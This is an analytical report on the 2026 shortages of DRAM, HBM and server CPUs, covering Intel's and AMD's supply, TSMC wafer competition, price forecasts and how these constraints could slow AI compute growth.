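Some buyers want to take on part of the risk of building too much capacity. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the lithography machines in them, according to Epoch AI. Multi-year purchase agreements also reduce the maker's risk, because it knows it can sell some of its future output, but neither arrangement shortens construction by much.

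### When the shortage could ease

Memory makers warn that the shortage will last until 2029 or 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. TechInsights (2026) also expects it to continue until late in the decade. The makers benefit from such warnings because buyers who fear a long shortage sign longer contracts at higher prices. Jason Chen, the chief executive of the PC maker Acer, has accused the memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins.

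TrendForce expects relief sooner, with prices falling from early 2028. In November 2026 it forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the last two. Together, these rises would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. In its pessimistic scenario for memory makers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027.

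This forecast depends partly on new factories, which should start production by 2028 according to Tom's Hardware, and partly on weaker demand. Consumers are buying fewer devices, and TrendForce thinks politics and a lack of power could slow data-center construction in the United States. It also thinks NVIDIA may lend less to smaller cloud companies and stricter export rules could reduce orders in Asia. If memory became easier to get because AI data centers needed less of it, something other than memory would be holding them back.

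The exact dates may be unreliable, because TrendForce has so far underestimated the shortage. In January 2026 it expected DRAM prices to rise by more than 70% over the whole year, but within weeks it forecast a larger increase for the first quarter alone.

Memory would still cost more than it used to, even after prices fall. GF Securities' main forecast for 2028 is $8 per gigabyte, half the 2027 peak but more than twice the old price Patel gives. Its forecasts for that year range from $4 to $12.

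Even after lowering its forecast, TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027, to $1.153 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Most of that increase would come from quarterly revenue having already risen by the end of 2026. The forecast implies revenue of about $240 billion in the last quarter of that year, and four quarters at that level would bring in more than $950 billion.

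Memory chips were still in short supply at the end of 2026. Some cloud companies, mainly Chinese ones, cut their orders for server DRAM in the fourth quarter, but American companies quickly took most of what they gave up. In the same quarter, server CPUs became easier to get, according to Financiarul, and cloud companies and server makers ordered more memory to go with them. The CPU shortage had apparently been holding back some demand for DRAM.

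## The supply of server CPUs

Intel and AMD supply most of the world's server CPUs. Intel makes its Xeon server chips mainly in its own factories, while AMD designs its EPYC chips and pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. Intel's data center revenue was $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 1% less than a year earlier, according to CRN Asia's *Intel warns of CPU shortage as it reports ‘improved execution’*. Over the same year, the four large US designers of AI chips more than doubled their spending on components.

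Intel was already short of capacity on two of its older manufacturing processes, so the flat quarter doesn't prove that buyers had lost interest in CPUs. Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said that supply had "tightened materially".

### From flat sales to a shortage

Intel ran short because it had filled some orders from stock during the second half of 2025, and by the new year that stock was gone (Intel, 2026). It had begun moving wafers from PC chips to server chips in the third quarter of 2025, but the additional server chips would not leave the factory until late in the first quarter of 2026. In January, Zinsner therefore expected the shortage to be worst in the first quarter and supply to improve each quarter after that.

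Supply did improve, but demand grew faster.

| Quarter | Intel's data center revenue | Change from a year earlier | Growth in AMD's server CPU sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $4.1 billion | −1% | |
| Q4 2025 | $4.7 billion | (+15% from the previous quarter) | |
| Q1 2026 | $5.05 billion | +22% | more than 50% |
| Q2 2026 | $6.3 billion | +59% | about 70% |
| Q3 2026 | $7.3 billion | +78% | more than 80% (forecast for the half-year) |

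Intel's figures come from its own results, the latest of which it published on October 29 (Intel, 2026). AMD's data center revenue, $8.5 billion in the third quarter, combines CPUs and GPUs, so the last column uses what the company has said about CPUs alone. Those statements appear in Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026), International Business Times' *AMD Stock Climbs After Management Lifts 2027 Data Center Outlook* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Spikes 6%* (2026).

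Intel's 78% growth overstates the increase in the number of CPUs. Its data center unit also sells custom chips, which brought in about $0.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Sales of these chips have since reached a rate of more than $5 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Intel Sees Data Center Chip Shortage Lasting Into 2027 Despite Capacity Push* (2026), an automated summary of remarks at a UBS event. If they had already reached that rate in the third quarter of 2026, the rest of the unit's revenue grew 55%. Prices also rose, perhaps by 20% to 30%. Intel probably sold between 20% and 50% more CPUs than a year earlier, depending on how much of the growth came from custom chips and higher prices. Many of these CPUs had more cores than older models, so the computing power Intel delivered grew faster than the number of chips.

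### Waiting times and prices

Before the shortage, a buyer could get a server CPU in one or two weeks. Press reports of 2026 lead times differ mainly because they cover different manufacturers and months.

| Report | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, customers in China | up to six months for certain CPUs | 8 to 10 weeks for some products |
| May 2026 | up to six months for some Xeons | 8 to 12 weeks |

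Evertiq's *Chinese customers face long waits for US-made server CPUs* (2026) credits the February figures to Reuters' sources, and Tech Times attributes the May figures to Nikkei Asia and people in the supply chain. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware reported waits of roughly six months for server CPUs in general, which fits only the worst Intel cases. Sims's *It's not just memory anymore* reports that one server manufacturer told Nikkei Asia its waits had grown from two weeks to several months.

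A simple calculation suggests that six months was not the typical wait, even for Intel's customers. If a maker fills orders in the sequence they arrive,

```
lead time = unfilled orders / output per week
```

For the wait to grow from two weeks to 26, unfilled orders have to grow by 24 weeks of output. If that takes half a year, customers must order almost twice as much as the factory makes in that time. Intel said its unmet Xeon demand in the first quarter of 2026 "starts with a B", for billion. If that demand was $1 billion, compared with sales of $5.05 billion, orders exceeded deliveries by about 20%, which would lengthen the average wait by less than three weeks per quarter.

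The longest waits therefore probably affected particular CPU models and low-priority customers. Some buyers may also have ordered early or placed the same order with several suppliers, which would have made demand look higher than it was.

CPU prices rose much less than DRAM prices. In February, Reuters' sources said that Intel's server CPU prices in China had risen by more than 10% on average. By spring, server CPU prices in general had risen another 10% to 20% since March, according to Tom's Hardware. Intel had raised prices in February and March and reportedly planned a third increase for May, which would bring its prices to about 30% above their 2025 level. AMD reportedly planned two more increases for the second and third quarters. In July, Intel (2026) confirmed that "pricing actions" had raised its average price, but it didn't say by how much.

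Buyers of complete servers also paid more for memory. The memory shortage tripled the cost of CPU servers with a lot of memory, according to *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026).

Long waits with modest price increases suggest that Intel and AMD allocated many of their scarce chips by contract and priority instead of selling them to the highest bidder. Intel rationed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons in China. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by July the two companies were pushing Chinese cloud and internet firms to make long-term commitments of a kind that buyers had previously made only for the scarcest parts.

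### Late 2026: easier for AMD's customers than for Intel's

Intel was still short of server CPUs at the end of the year. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said its third-quarter data center sales would have been higher without shortages of some raw materials and the shutdown of a factory in Israel, according to The Business Times' *Intel plunges after PC slump and supply snags hurt outlook* (2026). At the UBS event, Zinsner said he expected shortages to last through the first half of 2027. He doubted that Intel could meet all demand that year and expected the situation to improve in 2028. In January, he had expected the worst to be over by spring 2026.

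It is less clear whether AMD's server CPUs are in short supply. Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD’s Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, acknowledged on November 3 that the company had more demand than it could supply, but she was talking about the whole company, which also sells GPUs. Arab48's *مبيعات مراكز البيانات تقفز 97% وتدفع نمو إيرادات "إيه إم دي* (2026), citing the trade publication CRN, reports that an executive at Nor-Tech, which builds servers with AMD, Intel and NVIDIA chips, found AMD's server CPUs readily available. He had more trouble getting memory, especially 32 GB modules.

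His experience fits Financiarul's report that server CPUs became easier to get in the fourth quarter. By then, the shortage may have been mostly of Intel's chips. But Nor-Tech is only one buyer, and a cloud company that needs 100,000 CPUs could have a very different experience.

### What caused the shortage

Demand for server CPUs must have grown faster than either Intel or AMD had planned for. Intel's sales rose in every quarter, so the shortage didn't come from Intel making fewer CPUs. Intel's factories can't be the whole explanation either, because AMD makes its server chips elsewhere and its customers also had to wait. In March, Su said that AMD's customers thought they had perhaps "under-forecasted" demand.

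Some of this demand comes from agents and reinforcement learning, and some from replacing old servers. In January, Intel said that more power-efficient CPUs were encouraging customers to replace older ones, and that AI would add to that demand. Neither Intel nor the analysts and press reports give the share that comes from each source.

In July, Intel said that "AI-driven businesses" made up about 70% of its revenue. This isn't a useful measure of AI demand for server CPUs, because the whole data center unit brought in only 39% of revenue that quarter, so the 70% must include a lot of PC chips or other products.

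The two causes would be hard to separate even with complete sales records. A cloud company might replace old CPUs with fewer new ones to free up electricity for GPUs. It would be buying the new CPUs because of AI, even if no AI agent ever ran on them. Intel also combined the causes when it told Reuters that rapid adoption of AI had led to strong demand for "traditional compute".

Intel had trouble responding because its manufacturing was limited. The scarcest Xeons in early 2026 were the fourth and fifth generations, which Intel makes on its older Intel 7 process, according to PC Gamer's *Both Intel and AMD have warned Chinese customers of delays*. Tan said in January that yields, the share of chips that work, were lower than he wanted. Demand then moved to the newer Granite Rapids Xeons, made on its Intel 3 process, and capacity for those ran short. The accident in Israel added to the problem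 late in the year.

Intel hadn't planned for this much growth. Until January, it intended to cut capital spending in 2026. It then planned to keep spending flat or reduce it slightly, and in July it raised planned spending to more than $20 billion. New factory space and machines ordered in 2026 will produce few chips before late 2027.

Making more server CPUs takes more substrates as well as more wafers. A substrate is a small layered board that holds a server CPU's several dies and connects them to the rest of the server. Zinsner said in October that Intel was short of both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* (2026). Intel expects about 40% more substrate capacity in the second half of 2027.

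Shortages of other parts limit how many servers can be built. In spring 2026, buyers waited 35 to 40 weeks for power management chips and for baseboard management controllers, which let operators control a server remotely. TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments in 2026 from 20% to 13% because of these shortages, according to Tom's Hardware. A server maker that lacks these parts can't use all the CPUs it receives, so the shortages may have slightly eased the CPU shortage.

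### CPUs and accelerators on the same wafers

AMD, NVIDIA, Arm and Amazon have no factories for advanced chips and rely on TSMC. Capacity for TSMC's 3-nanometer family of manufacturing processes is especially scarce because accelerators and CPUs both need it. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, reports that NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 use these processes, as do Vera CPUs and the switches that connect the GPUs in a rack. Arm's new CPU and Amazon's Graviton5 are also 3-nanometer chips.

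Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Epoch AI, which measures something different, estimates 11% for the two years before that.

| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 and 2027 |
| AI's share | about 11% | just under 60%, then 86% |
| What counts as AI | accelerators from four US designers | accelerators, host CPUs and network chips |
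| Share of what | the world's leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers |

The years matter because NVIDIA's previous GPUs, the Blackwell generation, used an older process, and phones and PCs took up most 3-nanometer capacity. The totals also matter because if 3-nanometer wafers made up 40% of all leading-edge wafers, AI's 60% share of them would be 24% of all leading-edge wafers, plus any that AI chips used on other processes. AI's share of advanced wafers is therefore rising quickly, but not from 11% to 60% in one year.

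Chiam and colleagues include host CPUs in AI's share but put other CPUs in the remaining 40%, with phone chips. A Graviton5 in a server that runs agents' sandboxes would probably belong to that 40%. If AI takes 86% in 2027, only 14% will be left for phones, PCs and CPU servers combined, so making more accelerators could leave fewer CPUs for agents. The split is an estimate, since TrendForce reports that TSMC can't tell which CPUs go into AI data centers.

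TSMC is trying to get as many wafers as possible from its existing lines, but like the memory makers, it lacks clean rooms. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years. Until then, one customer can get more 3-nanometer wafers only if another gets fewer. Accelerator designers have an advantage because their chips are large and need complex packaging, so TSMC earns more from each one. Phone makers are the most likely to give up wafers, since expensive memory is reducing their sales.

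Intel has responded to its own shortage by buying a larger share of its PC chips from outside manufacturers, to free its factories for Xeons. This may have added to the demand at TSMC, because two of Intel's PC chip families, Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake, use TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

### How many CPUs a GPU costs

The number of chips that fit on a wafer depends mostly on their size. For a round wafer with diameter *d* and dies of area *A*, a common approximation is

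```
dies per wafer = π × (d/2)² / A − π × d / √(2A)
```

where the second part subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. Standard wafers are 300 millimeters across. Suppose a GPU needs two dies of 800 mm², which is close to the largest size that lithography machines can print in one piece, and a server CPU needs two dies of 400 mm². These are round numbers for illustration, not the measurements of particular products.

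Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, with *D* per unit of area, the share of flawless dies is

```
e^(−D × A)
```

With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 45% of the GPU dies and 67% of the CPU dies are flawless.

| | GPU | Server CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 64 | 143 |
| Chips per wafer if every die is usable | 32 | 71 |
| Chips per wafer if only flawless dies are usable | 14 | 48 |

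The actual numbers should be between the last two rows, because designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. Making one fewer GPU would free enough silicon for two to three and a half CPUs. Adding one CPU for every four GPUs would take 7% to 11% as many wafers as the GPUs, and adding one for every GPU would take 29% to 45%.

SemiAnalysis's own conversion gives far fewer GPUs per wafer than the example. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for phones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or about six per wafer. For Google's TPU v7, they get 14 per wafer. For Rubin, they may have counted the other 3-nanometer chips that each GPU needs, or assumed lower yields than in the example. If low yields of large dies explain the difference, giving up a GPU would free enough silicon for more CPUs than in the example.

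NVIDIA can also make CPUs from wafers it couldn't have used for GPUs, because Rubin GPUs, unlike CPUs, need HBM. If it has enough wafers for 110 GPUs but only enough HBM for 100, it can make 20 to 35 CPUs from the remaining silicon and still make all 100 GPUs. If wafers are scarcer than HBM, each additional CPU reduces the number of GPUs it can make.

### New suppliers, mostly at the same factory

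The shortage has attracted new sellers. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects sales of Vera CPUs without GPUs to become a multibillion-dollar business. Meta has agreed to use NVIDIA's older Grace CPU on its own, and later Vera. Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs are made from the same supply of wafers, so NVIDIA has to divide its allocation between them.

Arm developed its 136-core chip, called the AGI CPU, with Meta. Other early customers include OpenAI, Cloudflare and SAP. According to Tech Times, demand passed $20 billion within six weeks of the launch, and only the supply of wafers limited sales. The $20 billion figure may be a mistake, because it is ten times the $2 billion in sales that Arm expects for its fiscal years 2027 and 2028.

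Amazon designs the Graviton5 CPU for its own data centers. Meta's contract for tens of millions of Graviton5 cores makes it one of the five largest Graviton customers. Meta also has chip contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with NVIDIA, AMD, Google and others, but it went to Amazon specifically for CPUs.

Even so, if the contract covers 20 million cores, or about 104,000 chips, and each chip has the dimensions assumed above, TSMC would need only 1,500 to 2,200 wafers to make them. That is at most 0.5% of the wafers planned for phones in 2026.

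None of these products comes with a new factory, but they can still help, because they give buyers who can't get a Xeon more alternatives and TSMC can make CPUs from wafers that phone makers no longer want. While TSMC's lines are full, though, a new CPU design only changes which chips TSMC makes. The Meta contract reserves chips for one of Amazon's customers, so it adds to supply only if Amazon orders more Gravitons than it otherwise would have.

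Most of the new factory capacity specifically for CPUs comes from Intel.

| Response | New capacity? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Intel expands its Irish factory for Granite Rapids | Yes | by the end of 2027 |
| Intel equips a second factory in Arizona | Yes, but Intel hasn't said how much is for servers | not announced |
| Suppliers make more substrates for Intel | Yes | second half of 2027 |
| Intel converts lines in Oregon | No, they were meant for PC chips | second half of 2027 |
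| AMD moves supply from PC to server chips | No | possible now |
| NVIDIA, Arm and Amazon sell or use their own CPUs | No, TSMC's existing lines make them | already under way |

Intel plans to nearly double wafer output in Ireland and to more than double its total capacity for Granite Rapids. It is asking customers for cash to help its suppliers expand, according to MarketBeat. It has also raised output without new factories by improving yields and shortening production times, and these improvements account for much of the growth in 2026.

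AMD has also increased its output. It is working with suppliers to get more wafers, packaging and memory, and its orders may encourage TSMC to build more capacity. But AMD's CPU business has to compete for that capacity with every accelerator designer, including AMD's own GPU division. Intel's factories are valuable for AI data centers partly because Xeons made there don't use TSMC wafers that could go to GPUs.

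### A forecast that nearly doubled in three months

In May 2026, AMD forecast that the server CPU market would exceed $120 billion a year by 2030. It raised the forecast to more than $200 billion in July and about $220 billion in August, according to Wang's *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030* (2026). It repeated the last figure in early December. AMD expects the growth to come from CPUs that coordinate AI clusters, sandboxes for agents, and the general infrastructure behind them, according to 东方财富网's *AMD预计2030年服务器CPU市场规模达2200亿美元 Agentic AI推动需求增长* (2026).

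AMD's forecast starts from a market of about $25 billion "today", according to Outlook Business' *AMD sees compute mkt zooming to USD 2 trillion by 2030*. This probably refers to 2025, since Intel's data center unit alone now has annualized sales of $29 billion. The market would then have to grow by 37% a year to reach $120 billion in 2030, or by 54% a year to reach $220 billion.

A forecast in dollars reflects price increases and the move to larger chips as well as the number of chips sold. If the average server CPU costs twice as much in 2030 as in 2025, a $220 billion market would be 8.8 times as large in dollars but would represent only 4.4 times as many chips sold.

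AMD benefits from a high forecast, and it raised its estimate by 80% between May and August. Agents didn't become that much more important in three months, so the revision shows how uncertain the estimate is. AMD's short-term forecasts are easier to check. In September, it expected its server CPU sales to grow by more than 70% in 2027, and in November it expected them to double, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026).

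At the UBS event, Zinsner said the industry is expected to sell 30% more server CPUs in 2027, but he wouldn't promise that Intel's sales would grow as much. Intel will start the year with almost no stock, and most of its growth depends on capacity that arrives in the second half.

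## How shortages could slow the growth of AI compute

AI companies kept adding computing capacity quickly while memory and CPUs were scarce.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold so far | 2.6 times | mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | about 5 times (4 to 6) | since 2020 |
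| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | to late 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | to late 2026 |

The figures for all chips and for spending come from *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its recent findings. Anthropic's compute cost $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown much more slowly since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a pause between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not yet reported any Rubin sales for the quarter ending in July. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. So these data show no clear effect of the shortages yet.

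A shortage of CPUs or memory could slow growth by raising prices, so that the same budget buys less. It could also set a hard limit on how many accelerators companies can equip, or leave installed accelerators idle more of the time.

### What a higher memory price costs in time

Suppose a company has a fixed budget and buys memory and everything else in fixed proportions. If memory takes a share *s* of its spending and the price of memory rises by a factor *m*, the company can buy

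```
purchases = 1 / (1 + s × (m − 1))
```

times as much equipment as before. Deloitte (2026) expects large cloud companies to spend roughly 30% of their 2026 data center investments on memory, a figure it takes from SemiAnalysis. If the price of memory doubles, each unit of equipment costs 1.3 times as much, and purchases fall by 23%.

If computing capacity normally grows by a factor *g* per year, we can convert this into a delay:

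```
delay in months = 12 × ln(1 / purchases) / ln(g)
```

With *g* = 2.6, the company eventually reaches each level of capacity 3.3 months later than it otherwise would, but its capacity then grows as fast as before. The delay builds up gradually because the company keeps the chips it already has. After one year, total capacity is 14% below the old trend, which is a delay of about two months.

The result depends on memory's share of spending, and estimates of that share vary.

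| Memory's share | What the share describes | Fall in purchases if the price doubles | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | a one-gigawatt AI site | 13% | 1.8 months |
| 30% | large cloud companies, 2026 (Deloitte) | 23% | 3.3 months |
| 36% | large cloud companies, 2027 (Deloitte) | 26% | 3.9 months |
| 47% | large cloud companies, 2026 (TrendForce) | 32% | 4.8 months |

The 15% comes from multiplying two other Deloitte estimates. Memory makes up about a quarter of the cost of parts in high-end AI racks, and servers make up about 60% of the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site. Memory's share of cloud companies' overall spending is probably higher because they also buy memory for ordinary servers and storage.

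TrendForce forecasts that contract prices for ordinary DRAM will rise by at most 31% during 2027, which is less than another doubling. If memory makes up 30% of spending, a 31% increase would reduce purchases by 8.5% and delay compute growth by about one month. It would also raise memory's share of spending to 36%, matching Deloitte's figure for 2027.

The formula also applies to the past price increase. If memory now takes 30% of spending and all of it cost a seventh as much, as ordinary DRAM did in the third quarter of 2025, the same budget would buy 35% more equipment. At this share, the sevenfold increase therefore delayed growth by at most about four months. The actual delay should be shorter because HBM prices rose less.

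The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption of a fixed budget. Deloitte expects the large cloud companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2026, over twice what they had planned in January. A company that raises its budget by 30% can pay double for memory and still buy as much equipment as before. But if all buyers raise their budgets while factories produce the same amount, the extra money mostly drives the price up further. Higher budgets then determine who gets the memory, while the total supply grows only as factories expand.

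### CPU prices matter less

Sales figures provide a rough upper estimate of CPUs' share of data center costs. Intel's and AMD's data center units together had revenue of $15.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $63 billion a year at that rate. CSIS cites a projection that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will spend roughly $650 billion on AI-capable data centers in 2026. If these four companies bought everything the two units sold, including AMD's GPUs, that would be about 10% of their spending. The estimate leaves out CPUs that cloud companies design themselves but includes a lot of equipment that other customers buy.

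If CPUs account for 10% of spending, a doubling of their price would reduce purchases by 9% and delay the growth of compute by 1.2 months. Intel's prices reportedly rose to only about 30% above their 2025 level, which would cause a delay of 11 days. The effect on reinforcement learning would be even smaller, since sandboxes at Amazon cost at most 4% as much as the GPUs.

CPU prices alone are therefore unlikely to slow AI noticeably. A company that can't get CPUs has a more serious problem.

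### How many GPUs the available CPUs can support

If each GPU needs a certain number of CPUs, then

```
GPUs supported ≤ AI's share of CPU output × total CPU output / CPUs needed per GPU
```

In a made-up example, factories produce 20 million server CPUs a year, AI companies get 20% of them, and each GPU needs half a CPU. The AI companies' 4 million CPUs support 8 million GPUs. If these companies outbid other buyers and double their share to 40%, they can support 16 million GPUs without any new factories.

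AI companies can afford to outbid other buyers for CPUs. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and generates no revenue without a CPU, so its owner can pay far more for that CPU than a company that needs it to run a website.

This solution stops working once AI's share of CPU output approaches 100%. Suppose CPU output grows by 30% a year, the increase Intel's chief financial officer said the industry expects for 2027, while the number of GPUs grows by 60%. AI's share then has to grow by about 23% a year (1.6 / 1.3 ≈ 1.23).

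| CPUs needed per GPU | AI's share of CPU output at the start | Time until AI needs all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 7.8 years |
| 1 | 40% | 4.4 years |
| 2 | 80% | 1.1 years |

In practice, the limit would take effect earlier, because banks, hospitals and phone networks would pay almost any price for essential CPUs. From then on, the number of GPUs could grow only as fast as CPU output. If new GPU generations would otherwise help multiply total computing power by 2.6 each year, the slower growth in GPU numbers would reduce that to 2.1.

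Intel and AMD also allocate many chips by contract, so a lab that suddenly needs more CPUs may wait months even if it offers the highest price. But the inequality counts only new CPUs. A cloud company can also run agents on servers it already owns, leaving fewer for other customers.

### The same limit for DRAM

For DRAM, we can replace the made-up numbers with estimates. Chiam and colleagues calculated how much memory would become available in 2026 if companies shipped fewer phones, PCs and other consumer devices. Their figures imply that these devices use about 28% of all DRAM and that HBM makes up about 9%. Since HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as other DRAM, it uses 22% to 28% of DRAM wafer area.

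Under the assumptions in the section on memory supply, one Rubin GPU with fully equipped host memory takes as much silicon as 1,600 to 1,900 GB of ordinary DRAM. The table shows how many such GPUs the released memory could support if makers could turn it into any kind of DRAM. The last row extends the estimates to a case where consumer production stops completely.

| Fall in consumer shipments | DRAM released, as a share of the total | Additional Rubin GPUs |
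|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.7 to 0.9 million |
| 25% | 7% | 1.8 to 2.1 million |
| 50% | 14% | 3.6 to 4.3 million |
| 100% | 28% | 7.3 to 8.6 million |

Eight million Rubin GPUs would fill 20 gigawatts of data centers built to NVIDIA's design, so consumer devices are a large reserve of memory. However, AI companies can use that reserve only once. Chiam and colleagues expected shipments to fall by 10% to 15% anyway and thought memory makers had already planned for this.

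A 25% fall would free almost 80% as many bits as all HBM contains. But HBM needs much more silicon per bit, so memory makers could use the freed wafers to make only 20% to 27% more HBM.

Buyers can also equip each GPU with less memory. NVIDIA tripled the host memory per CPU from 512 GB with Grace to 1,536 GB with Vera. A buyer who returned to 512 GB could equip 35% to 44% more GPUs with the same silicon. But adding enough CPU servers to provide one more CPU per GPU, each with as much memory as in NVIDIA's CPU racks, would nearly halve the number of GPUs that a given supply of DRAM can support.

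### GPUs that arrive but do less work

The useful work GPUs do depends on how many there are and the share of time they are busy. If a CPU shortage cut that share from 60% to 50%, the GPUs would do 17% less work, equivalent to a 2.3-month delay at current growth. Utilization can't keep falling every year, so this too would delay growth once rather than slow it permanently.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much GPU time AI companies lost to the CPU shortage, and public benchmarks may not show the problem. In AA-AgentPerf, which NVIDIA describes on its developer site, the research firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. It replaces the tool calls with simulated pauses (median one second) that are the same for every system, so a cluster with too few CPUs to run tools would score as well as one with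 plenty.

NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200 in this test. To match that with real agents, an operator would also need enough CPUs to handle up to 20 times as many tool calls.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a compute crunch

Users can run short of compute even if supply grows on schedule. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 GPUs could generate. By the end of 2025, there were 3.4 million of these GPUs, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The researchers assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, and that each user received at least 35 tokens per second.

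For each stage of a request, they calculated the time the GPUs need for arithmetic and the time they need to move data, and took the longer of the two. With 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request on a GB200 rack. Moving data takes 869 milliseconds for the whole batch, mostly to read the weights again for each token, plus 0.5 milliseconds per request. Since the two can overlap,

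```
time per batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds
```

where *B* is the number of requests. Memory bandwidth is the limit up to about 870 simultaneous requests, and arithmetic is the limit beyond that. With 25,000 input tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 requests.

The researchers then added the effect of speculative decoding, in which a small model generates several draft tokens and the large one checks them together. Finally, they compared their predictions with 111 real test runs. The predictions fit best when they assumed that GPUs reach 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, which lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

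| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Worldwide output per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion tokens |
| 25,000 | 6 billion tokens |
| 128,000 | 500 million tokens |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts output by a factor of 40. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4 times a year, while available indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, have grown about tenfold. It concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents with long contexts.

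Today's supply and demand are less alarming than these growth rates. One estimate puts all tokens processed worldwide at about 5 billion per second, but this probably includes input tokens. If every request had 128,000 input tokens, only 39 million tokens per second would be output, compared with a capacity of 500 million. At Epoch AI's growth rates, demand would take almost two and a half years to catch up, or more than three years with 8,000-token requests.

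Some of that capacity isn't available to users, because labs also train on these GPUs and need spare capacity for busy hours. Leading models may also be larger than Kimi K2.6. If only a quarter of the estimated capacity were available, demand would catch up in one to two years. The estimate leaves out older GPUs and other companies' chips, which would lengthen that time.

Epoch AI also estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as employees at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. For the upper end, it assumes that 14 million engineers each spend $300 a day, the reported maximum for some engineers at Apple, and buy tokens at Kimi's low prices. That would cost their employers $4.2 billion a day, which seems too high for the near future, but even the lower end would use 40% of the long-context capacity.

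Epoch AI's estimate of long-context capacity is probably too low for agents. It treats each request as a single turn, so the GPUs have to process all 128,000 input tokens. In the coding sessions recorded at SemiAnalysis, more than 96% of the input was reusable. GPUs can skip most of the input processing if the operator has enough memory to keep the caches, so the memory shortage may affect agents more than the estimate suggests.

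### Does faster growth in inference capacity remove the problem?

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reported a more favorable trend. The computing power of all AI chips grew 2.6 times, while their capacity to serve agents grew 4.6 times. Li measured this capacity with an index that includes computing speed, memory and the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index.

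*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the findings, describes the index as an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only half of its peak computing power. The estimate that total capacity grew 4.6 times in a year has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 times.

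If demand grows tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold a year when supply grows 3.4-fold, and 2.2-fold when supply grows 4.6-fold. In the example with 128,000 input tokens and all the estimated capacity available, the faster supply growth means demand would catch up in 3.3 years instead of 2.4. The November finding therefore makes a shortage less urgent, but demand would still outgrow supply.

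The improvement may also not last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. If new capacity keeps growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow to about 3.3 times a year, close to the May estimate. Epoch AI expects the next step, from GB300 to Rubin, to raise capacity per GPU by a factor of only 2.2.

These capacities are calculated, but in a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300 systems reached about half of what the index predicts. The index also covers only the accelerators. If operators used all the additional capacity for agents with the same tools, they would need 4.6 times as much CPU capacity to run those tools. Intel probably sold only 20% to 50% more server CPUs than a year earlier, so faster inference could make a CPU shortage worse.

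### Which part is the limit?

The scarcest part determines how many accelerators companies can run. If that part is HBM, a CPU shortage doesn't reduce that number further, however long the wait for CPUs, and more HBM helps only until another part runs short.

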